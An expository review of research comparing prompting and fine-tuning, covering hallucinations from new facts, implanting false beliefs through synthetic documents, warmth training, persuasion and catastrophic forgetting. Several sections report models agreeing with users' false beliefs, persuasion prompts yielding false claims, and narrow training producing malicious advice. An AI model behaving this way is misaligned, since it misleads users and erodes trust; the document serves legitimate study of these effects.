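Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to distinguish guessing from overwriting. They first repeated the earlier experiment with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts kept out of training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When they trained on known facts only, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

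They then taught the model invented places, each paired with a real country. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale. Both kinds should do equal harm if unknown answers simply teach a model to guess, so the difference suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation. With 10,000 places, the loss in accuracy rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the invented names came closer to those of real cities.

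Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference in shared storage. Suppose that for Milan, Italy's score leads Greece's by 2.0. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Bergadena, and also for Milan, in proportion to how much the two names' representations overlap. If each new Greek place adds 0.4 times the overlap, ten places with an overlap of 0.7 add 2.8, and the model now puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1 they add only 0.4, and Milan stays in Italy. (These numbers are invented. Real datasets assign places to many countries, so the pushes partly cancel.)

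In the full version of this theory, the damage grows with the number of new facts times the average squared overlap. For a fixed number of facts, this ranks the four types of name correctly by damage, but it gets the amounts wrong. The random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so by this formula a million of them should do more damage than 10,000 realistic names with a similarity of 0.71, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative. The experiment also doesn't completely rule out guessing as an explanation, because a habit learned from strings like Loc_fcfb46ee might not carry over to questions about ordinary names.

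### Which part of the model changes?

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of its factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, it learned 94% of the new facts, but its accuracy on the old ones fell to 78%. Zucchet and colleagues also found that attention patterns hardly changed, and they reproduced the main effects in a toy network with no attention layers.

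Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, give attention a larger role in explaining these errors. In their experiments, models trained on new facts attended less to the person's name in a question and made more errors. Keeping the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training reduced the errors. On real-world questions, however, errors decreased even as attention to names fell further, so lost attention can't fully explain them.

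Their experiments on the training data used invented people with four kinds of fact: birth year, death year, university and subject studied. Replacing every fact of one kind with unknown ones cut accuracy on that kind by more than half, and also reduced it on the other kinds and on real-world questions. A small set of new facts did much more harm when the dataset had no known facts of the same kind. The overall share of new facts can therefore be misleading. A dataset that is 95% familiar may still reduce accuracy if the other 5% contains, say, all of its prices.

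The errors also spread to other tasks, especially those with similar wording. After a model was trained on facts it didn't know in one reasoning task, its accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

The order of the training examples also mattered. When known facts came last and made up a fifth of the training data, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. Most of these experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the researchers checked the main findings on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

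### How much this matters in ordinary instruction tuning

Fine-tuning on most instruction datasets usually does less damage, because they aren't lists of obscure facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on facts it had known well rose from 82.0% to about 87%, then fell to 79.5% by the end of training. Comparing only the start and end therefore misses most of the loss.

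Self-distillation reduced the loss by penalising the model when its probabilities moved away from those of a frozen copy saved early in training. It raised the final Alpaca figure to 85.2%. In the main experiment, the model lost about 2 points instead of 15 and still learned almost as many new facts.

The best evidence for guessing also comes from real instruction data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a public dataset into separate claims and questioned a base model, Qwen 3 4B, to see which ones it knew. It could recall 79% of the factual claims. They then trained the model on three versions of the data, in which known claims made up all, half or none of the factual content, and asked for biographies of 500 people.

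| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three versions contained the same 302 examples of refusals, so the fall from 214 refusals to 4 suggests that unknown claims teach a model to answer when it lacks the knowledge. But the model trained only on known claims was more cautious, not better informed. Compared with the half-known version, it made about 62% fewer unsupported claims but also 37% fewer supported ones. The half-known and fully unknown versions had almost the same accuracy, so the harm isn't linear here, unlike in the study by Gekhman and colleagues.

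Guessing and overwriting probably both happen, because they explain different errors. Overwriting explains why a model gets Milan wrong when it used to get it right, while guessing explains why it invents a biography of someone it never learned about.

### One invented fact by both routes

"Ilse Varnholt composed *The Glass Harbour*" and "*The Glass Harbour* is set in Lisbon" are two made-up statements. A developer could put both in a model's prompt, or fine-tune the model on them until it can complete each one.

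| Question | Statements in the prompt | Model trained on the statements |
|---|---|---|
| What did Ilse Varnholt compose? | Easy, the answer is in the text | Usually right after enough training |
| Who composed *The Glass Harbour*? | Easy, the answer is in the text | Often wrong |
| In which city is Varnholt's work set? | Usually right | Unreliable |

The reversed question is hard for the trained model because the loss directly rewards predicting the names only in the order they appear in the training sentence. Training might raise the probability of "The Glass Harbour" after "Ilse Varnholt composed" from almost zero to 0.9, but the probability of "Ilse Varnholt" after "The Glass Harbour was composed by" can stay near zero. When the sentence is in the prompt, both names are in the input, and the model can look up either one from the other.

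Answering the question about the city takes two steps, from Varnholt to the title and from the title to Lisbon. Training on the examples reinforces each step separately but never the combination. In a prompt, the two sentences are next to each other and the model only has to connect them.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested questions like these on Gemini 1.5 Flash, supplying the same information through the prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as a director called Daphne Barrington. The fine-tuning text put each name before its description, while the test gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names. The model was nearly always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning.

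That is worse than the 25% expected from random choice. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the model always preferred those names. Part of the near-zero score therefore reflects a learned preference for the wrong names, as well as a failure to learn the reversal.

The tests of two-step inference used nonsense statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned models did better than chance, but prompted models did much better than fine-tuned ones. The gap was smaller on simple reversals with nonsense words, such as being told that femp are more dangerous than glon and inferring that glon are less dangerous than femp.

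Fine-tuning also did somewhat better when the facts belonged to a larger set of related facts. If the training data state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model has another way to conclude that eagles are birds. Neither method did well on categories for which the data gave only one fact.

Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite with invented grammars, where fine-tuning beat prompting. The tasks are different enough to explain this. Training is good at teaching a pattern shared by hundreds of examples, which is what a model needs to recognise a new string from a grammar. But seeing hundreds of similar statements doesn't help much with the question about Lisbon, which requires combining two particular ones.

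If the facts have to be in the weights, it helps to train on rephrasings, reversals and further inferences as well. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write these with the training data in its prompt, then added them to the fine-tuning set. The fine-tuned model then often matched or beat the prompted one. For the opera, this would mean also training on "*The Glass Harbour* is by Ilse Varnholt" and "Varnholt's opera is set in Lisbon". The method works best when the developer can anticipate which connections people will ask about. The researchers tested the model on choosing between ready-made answers, so they didn't measure errors in free writing.

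### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

It is easy to get a model to treat Varnholt as real because it has learned nothing that contradicts her existence. A false statement about something familiar is a harder test. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat 24 false claims as true, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive system prompt, an editing technique that alters selected weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that present the claim as true.

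Both the prompted and the document-trained models used the false claims in related tasks. For example, the false claim about cake could turn up in code for a smart oven or in an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Models changed by weight editing didn't use the claims this consistently.

The difference appeared when another model argued against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave it up, while the document-trained models mostly kept it. Telling the models to rely on common sense had a similar effect. Even document training produced weaker beliefs when the claim was absurd. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

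This counts against prompting only if the prompt is right. If a document in the prompt contains a mistake, a user can usefully correct the model. But a shop's chatbot might abandon a correct new price when a customer insists on the old one. Slocum and colleagues tested only false claims, so their results don't show how often a model would abandon true ones.

A prompted model is also more likely to mention where a claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model went along with them in 30% of its answers, but it did so without mentioning the prompt as the source in only 8% of its answers. Mentions in the model's written reasoning were counted too, and many products hide that reasoning, so users may see fewer of them.

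This caution depends on how the model was trained. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false facts, and each document began with its fact in a special tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model treated new facts in the tag as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. Fine-tuning separate models on one false fact each made them worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, although their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

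### Retrieval as an alternative to training

A long collection of facts may not fit in a prompt, and even if it does, the model may use it badly. Lampinen and colleagues gave their model only one in eight documents from the largest datasets, partly because other material in a long context interfered with its answers. Retrieval avoids much of this by searching the collection for passages relevant to each question and adding only those to the prompt.

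Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't overwrite old knowledge or teach the model to guess. If a revised version of *The Glass Harbour* moves the setting to Porto, someone can correct one document instead of retraining the model.

Errors depend on the search as well as the model. Suppose the search finds the right passage 90% of the time and the model reads it correctly 95% of the time. About 86% of answers will be right because of the retrieved text. The question about Varnholt's city is harder because it needs two passages, and the one about Lisbon may not mention Varnholt, so a search for the name could easily miss it. If each passage has a separate 90% chance of being found, the figure drops to 77%. Searching again once the title is known can help, but it takes more time.

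Retrieval can also return a passage that is out of date or false. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues and by Sutradhar and Roger suggest that a model will sometimes follow such a passage. But the false claims in those experiments were in system prompts, and a model may respond differently to a retrieved document.

Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval or further pretraining over supervised fine-tuning for adding facts, but they base this on earlier work and test neither alternative. The experiments on fine-tuning support at least the advice against supervised fine-tuning. Retrieval is the better starting point for facts that change often or need a visible source. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a stable set of facts that the model must use without a search, provided the training data state those facts in both directions, include inferences from them, and contain plenty of facts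 the model already gets right.

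## Does accuracy fall because of the method or because of the behaviour requested?

Both the method and the behaviour requested can lower accuracy, and few experiments separate them cleanly. Models trained to be warm agree with more false beliefs, and a prompt asking for warmth can have the same effect, so the warmth itself seems to cause part of the drop in accuracy. But training on ordinary conversations can also reduce accuracy without changing the model's tone, and a prompt that gives the model a persona unrelated to the question can reduce it too.

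### How to tell the two costs apart

A good test uses prompting and fine-tuning to produce the same behaviour, and also includes a control for each method that doesn't ask for that behaviour. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. It gets 30 wrong after fine-tuning on warm replies, but only 23 wrong after fine-tuning on the same replies in their original tone. Training then accounts for 3 of the 10 extra errors and warmth for the other 7. If the model without fine-tuning gets 26 wrong when a prompt asks for warmth and 21 wrong with a neutral prompt of the same length, adding a prompt accounts for 1 of the 6 extra errors and warmth for the other 5.

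The remedy depends on whether the method or the behaviour causes the errors. If training causes them, a developer can avoid them by changing the data or using a prompt instead. If the behaviour causes them, switching methods won't help much, and the developer has to ask for less of the behaviour or limit it to conversations that need it. The fall in Qwen's truthfulness score after persona training could have had either cause.

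### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) make the fullest comparison in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 1,617 public conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply as a close and supportive friend might put it, without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They tested each model after two epochs, when its warmth had almost stopped rising.

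The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, just over 5 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user sounded sad, for example by mentioning bad news, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It was about 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. Warm training increased sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's belief whether or not it is right.

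*Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The new title is more cautious, and the revision adds GPT-4o to two follow-up tests. The average rise in errors is still 7.43 points, although both versions' abstracts give it as 10 to 30 points.

The preprint's detailed results, which cover five models in 18 situations each (90 combinations), help to reconcile the two figures. Accuracy losses range from 0.25 percentage points, for the small Llama on plain questions (those without added remarks), to 27.5 points, for Qwen when the user was sad and believed something false. Only about a third of the combinations reach 10 points, and most of those come from Mistral and Qwen. The abstract's range therefore describes the worse cases, while 7.43 is the average for plain questions.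 In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warm chatbots are up to 30% less accurate, which does not distinguish percentage points from relative loss. In Qwen's worst case, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, which is a drop of 27.5 points, or 36% in relative terms.

Most of the models don't seem to have lost much general ability. Their scores barely changed on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, although the small Llama fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. These tests give a model little opportunity to reassure or agree with anyone, so a developer who ran only them would miss most of the harm. Warm replies were also shorter, but the error rate still rose by 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

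### The same training with a cold tone, and the same warmth from a prompt

To check whether any fine-tuning would have reduced accuracy as much, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on the same conversations rewritten to be direct and unemotional. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The researchers also gave the original models a system prompt with the warmth instructions. In the preprint, they ran both tests on the larger Llama and Qwen models.

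| Change in accuracy, in points | Warm training | Cold training | Warm system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, plain question | −4.8 | +7.1 | +4.4 |
| Llama 70B, false belief | −4.5 | +5.9 | +0.5 |
| Llama 70B, sad user with false belief | −10.2 | +4.2 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 32B, plain question | −9.7 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Qwen 32B, false belief | −13.2 | +0.1 | −9.3 |
| Qwen 32B, sad user with false belief | −27.5 | −0.2 | −10.3 |

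Training models to be cold did almost no harm, so these results give little reason to think that fine-tuning in general lowers accuracy. Prompting Qwen to be warm also lowered its accuracy, without changing its weights, which is further evidence that warmth is a cause. For Llama, though, the same prompt improved answers to plain questions and caused only small losses elsewhere.

Both versions of the paper report that the warm prompt lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama when users stated false beliefs. The largest drops in the preprint's table are 11.8 points for Qwen and 3.7 for Llama. The table averages over all four sets of questions, so the higher figures may come from a single set, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

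Cold training also changes the model's behaviour, by making it blunt, so it isn't a neutral comparison. If bluntness makes a model more accurate, that gain could hide a loss caused by the training. Refusals also complicate the comparison. The larger Llama declined 633 medical questions before training, 50 after warm training and 710 after cold training. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the accuracy scores, so the warm model was scored on questions that the other two declined, some of which may have been unusually hard. Refusals can't fully explain the fall in accuracy, because GPT-4o declined about as many medical questions as before training and its overall accuracy still fell.

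### Training with no change of tone

A more neutral control is to train on the original replies without rewriting them, as Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, using either the original replies or warm versions. Three of their tests, on trivia, misconceptions and medicine, draw on the same question sets as the warmth study. The table gives the average change across these three tests.

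| Change in accuracy, in points | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. The warm replies led to a slightly larger drop in two models and a smaller one in the third. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the long, casual conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

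These results seem to contradict the cold-training experiment, but the two studies differ. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and mostly different models. Their control kept ChatGPT's old replies word for word, while in the cold-training experiment GPT-4o rewrote every reply and may have improved some of them. The old replies may also have contained facts the models didn't know, and training on such facts can by itself make a model less accurate. Neither study trained the same model on original, warm and cold replies, which would show how much each of these differences matters.

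Measured accuracy can also fall because of how answers are marked. The trivia test required a match with the reference answer, so a model that changed its phrasing could lose marks without saying anything false. The other two tests were multiple choice.

The study's evidence on sycophancy doesn't fully support its title. In its test of whether models resist agreeing with users, the models without warm training resisted only 4% to 6% of the time. Warm training could hardly have lowered that rate much, so the test can't rule out the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

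Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth itself does make models less honest under pressure, meaning less likely to hold a true belief and not contradict it when pushed. They wrote 4,803 training examples that resembled the test tasks, in two versions. One was warm throughout, while the other was warm for emotional support, direct for maths and firm where a user might be seeking agreement. All three models scored lower when trained on the uniformly warm version, by 15 points for Llama, 29 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. Both versions used the same prompts, so the difference comes from the replies. The test had only 125 questions, however, so the DeepSeek gap could be due to chance.

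### How much warmth to ask for in a prompt

Shi and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for increasing amounts of warmth. GPT-4o-mini's score on school maths problems fell steadily from 91.5% with the least warmth to 84.6% with the most. A prompt asking for warmth in every reply cut its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. When the prompt asked for empathy only in response to emotional messages, the maths score stayed within about a percentage point of the starting level, and the trivia score was higher than with any other prompt.

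The small Llama's maths score rose instead, from 39.0% to 64.6%, with the prompt for constant warmth. Shi and colleagues think the longer prompt helped it reason. The 39.0% may also be low because the comparison prompt told the model to answer directly. In the warmth study, which let the models work step by step, the same Llama solved 77% of these problems. Warmth therefore probably didn't cause the improvement. The prompt for constant warmth also halved the model's medical reasoning score, from 43.4% to 21.7%.

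Newer models show a similar conflict between correcting users and supporting them. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in simulated conversations. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but also made every model more likely to withhold support that the user deserved. About half of these new failures were severe. A second prompt asked for accuracy but explicitly allowed warmth, and two of the four models tested with it still gave too little support. Both experiments used only prompts, so the conflict can occur without fine-tuning.

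### Persuasion and the number of claims

Asking for persuasion can make a model less accurate for another reason. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, and measured how far their opinions moved compared with people who had no such conversation. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

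Further training after pretraining (post-training) raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. Accuracy generally fell where persuasiveness rose, but supervised fine-tuning, one of two very different post-training methods, didn't follow this pattern.

| Method | Models | Change in persuasion | Change in accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +0.26 | +4.89 |
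| Choosing replies with a reward model | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +2.32 | −2.22 |

Both columns are in percentage points. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The gain in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance, but the models became more accurate. GPT-4o had written many of the conversations in that earlier round, so the Llama models may have become more accurate by imitating a better model.

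The reward model was a separate version of GPT-4o trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. The chatbot's weights didn't change, so the loss of accuracy came from selecting for persuasion among replies it could already write.

Prompting caused larger losses of accuracy in some models. The most persuasive prompt asked for plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be persuasive. With this prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

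The information prompt also led GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. At those rates, a person would hear at least nine false claims instead of about two. A model that has to supply 25 supporting facts may run out of ones it can state reliably and start adding doubtful ones, though the study didn't test this explanation directly.

The false claims don't seem to make the replies more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use made-up information, which produced more false claims but no clear gain in persuasion. A developer might therefore be able to correct false claims before sending a reply without losing much persuasive power. Asking for fewer facts would probably reduce persuasion more, because each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on average.

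The fine-tuning result shows that fine-tuning doesn't always lower accuracy. But the training didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to be more persuasive without becoming less accurate.

### Expert personas

Many people write prompts such as "You are an expert physician" hoping for better answers. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) compared such prompts with fine-tuning. They had each model answer questions with and without expert personas and judge which answers were better. They then trained the model on the persona answers it preferred, with the persona text removed. This is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one.

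The table gives accuracy on MMLU and how often the models refused harmful requests. For the refusal tests, the prompt described a safety monitor.

| Model | MMLU: original | With prompt | After training | Refusals: original | With prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 67.4% | 60.3% | 67.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 52.9% | 62.0% | 51.4% |
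| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 85.5% | 87.4% | 84.3% |

Llama scored far higher on MMLU when trained than when prompted. But the trained Llama also refused no more often than the original, so it may have kept its accuracy because it had hardly changed. The trained Qwen lost 4.3 points on MMLU with no gain in refusals, so the training itself seems to have caused that loss.

Prompting left Llama's weights unchanged, so the model can't have forgotten anything. On social science questions, the prompted Llama scored 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the persona disrupted how it chose or formatted its answers. Hu and colleagues think personas push models towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. In one of their examples, Mistral was asked for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without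 a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when told to be a maths expert.

Across all 12 personas, most of which had nothing to do with the question, Llama averaged 49.1% on MMLU and Qwen 66.9%. These averages are not far from the models' scores with matching experts, so most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from having a persona in the prompt at all, rather than from the particular expertise requested.

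Other studies found less harm. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas usually helped or made no clear difference. But adding irrelevant details to a persona lowered scores by up to almost 30 points. Their suggested ways of making prompts more robust worked only for the largest and most capable models.

Newer models also seem to stay fairly accurate when given a role. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, compared answers to real user requests with and without the role the user had assigned. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the role, scores for correct specialist content rose in seven models and fell by 4.6 points in Claude. Scores for avoiding unsupported details, such as invented references, changed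 by less than 3 points in either direction, although the paper's summary presents the increase in such details as a main finding. A model judge assigned these scores without looking anything up, so it could have missed plausible mistakes.

The clearer decline was in following exact rules, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. Compliance fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. A persona can therefore make an answer more expert but still break a program that depends on the answer's format.

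### Comparing equal amounts of the behaviour

A method can look safer because it changes the model less. Suppose training raises warmth by two units and adds 10 errors per 100 questions, while a prompt raises it by one unit and adds 5. Both methods add 5 errors per unit of warmth, so a longer or stronger prompt might match the training in both warmth and errors.

Hu and colleagues found signs that, within prompting alone, a stronger change in behaviour comes with a larger loss of accuracy. On one set of attempts to get around Qwen's safety rules, a minimal safety persona raised refusals by 8.9 points and a long one raised them by 17.7. In their MMLU tests of Qwen, minimal personas lowered accuracy by about 4 points and long ones by about 5. A developer who wants more of a behaviour may have to accept a larger loss of accuracy, whichever method they use.

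The warmth study didn't match its prompted and trained models for warmth, so the larger accuracy losses after training don't prove that training reduces accuracy more than prompting does at the same level of warmth. The researchers saved copies of each model at several points during training, so someone could find the copy whose replies are as warm as the prompted model's and compare their errors.

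Sahler and Jentzsch's emotion experiment comes closest to comparing models at equal strength of behaviour, though it wasn't designed to. Fine-tuning barely changed the measured strength of the emotion but lowered correctness, so the requested emotion can't explain the loss. The training is a probable explanation, though the test was small.

Matching two models on average warmth may not be enough, because one could still become much warmer than the other when a user is upset. In the warmth study, Qwen's accuracy fell most for those users, so a fair comparison would have to match the models on sad messages as well as ordinary ones.

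## What else does fine-tuning change, and can the damage be limited?

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model worse at things it used to do well. It can also bring out new habits in situations the training examples never covered. Developers can reduce the loss of skills, mostly by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. New habits are harder to prevent, because a developer has to know which ones to look for.

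### Why narrow training reaches other inputs

A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so fine-tuning it on one task can change its output on another. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, 1 and 0. It multiplies each input number by its weight and adds the results. On an old task, the input is (1, 0) and the model correctly outputs 1. On a new task, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 3. Both weights affect the new task's output equally, so training raises both by the same amount, to 2 and 1. The model now correctly outputs 3 on the new task, but its output on the old task has changed from 1 to 2.

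The model could have learned the new task harmlessly by leaving w₁ at 1 and raising w₂ to 2. Training didn't favour that solution because the loss function covered only the new task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls such losses of ability irreversible without retraining, but a developer who kept the original weights can go back to them.

Fine-tuning can make a model lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also cause a trait to spread beyond the training task. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice even though it can still do arithmetic. Standard benchmarks will usually reveal a lost skill such as arithmetic, but they will miss the malicious advice unless someone has written a test for it.

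### How much models forget, and whether LoRA helps

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on programming or maths examples for up to 16 epochs. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would average about 33%.

After training on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% on these tests, compared with 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64. But LoRA at that rank solved fewer new coding problems, 41.7% after four epochs compared with 49.7% for full fine-tuning after eight. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less. It also kept more variety among 50 answers to the same coding problem.

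LoRA had no such advantage in maths. Full fine-tuning reached 64.2% on school maths problems, and LoRA at rank 256 reached 63.4%. Forgetting was almost equal after 16 epochs, when full fine-tuning scored 55.9% on the old tests and LoRA scored 56.7%. Biderman and colleagues judged that full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting in maths.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares models that fit the new task equally well and still finds less forgetting with LoRA, so LoRA's benefit doesn't come only from learning less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning in a test on RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model. LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so a developer can easily set it too high.

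Training for fewer epochs is the simplest remedy. Biderman and colleagues found that forgetting generally got worse with longer training. In maths, full fine-tuning reached 64.1% after two epochs, and two more epochs added only 0.1 points. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and attention dropout, which switches off random connections during training, are standard ways to prevent overfitting, but both led to about as much forgetting as plain full fine-tuning.

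*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) did better with a more targeted penalty, applied when LoRA changes the weights estimated to matter most for the old skills. This reduced forgetting by roughly four percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA, but stronger penalties made the model learn less, or learn more slowly.

### Staying close to the original model

The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to how much a model will forget. A better one is how far its answers have moved, which researchers measure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

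D(q ‖ p) = Σ q × ln(q / p)

Here p is the original model's probability for each answer and q is the trained model's. Suppose the original model gives one correct answer with probability 0.6, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. Training could remove the wrong answer in several ways.

| After training | Likelier correct answer | Less likely correct answer | Divergence |
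|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both in proportion | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Keeps only the likelier one | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Keeps only the less likely one | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

All three trained models always answer correctly, but one has moved much further from the original model than the others. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards whichever answers the dataset contains, even ones it would rarely have chosen.

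Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested in *RL's Razor* whether this distance predicts forgetting. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left scores on those benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on maths.

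Divergence on prompts from the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition network it explained 96%, while measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%. These divergence figures weight each difference by the original model's probabilities. The version in the formula above explained 93% in the small network.

The smaller losses don't seem to come from reinforcement learning itself. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried SFT on the model's own correct answers, generating new ones as the model changed, and this caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. In the image network, SFT on labels chosen to minimise divergence caused even less.

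This may be because the loss is steepest for the tokens a model least expects, so those tokens cause the largest updates. *MixSD* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, that unlikely tokens force changes that disturb earlier behaviour. The drawback of training a model on its own answers is that it can't learn from answers it never gives. If it is right once in 1,000 attempts, the developer needs about 1,000 attempts for each usable example.

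Other experiments show a less consistent pattern. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on a biomedical one, though each combination of model and task had only six runs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that, in a simplified mathematical setting, SFT can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the original model strongly prefers a single kind of answer.

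*TMS* (2026) proves that the change in a model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't exceed the average of √(2D). If D is 0.02 on every test prompt, the score can move by at most 0.2. For this limit to cover old skills, D has to be measured on prompts that test those skills, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task. A model could stay close to its original behaviour on chemistry questions and still drift on poems.

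### Divergence penalties and old data

A developer can put the distance into the loss directly:

L = L_CE + λ × Σ D(p_θ ‖ p₀)

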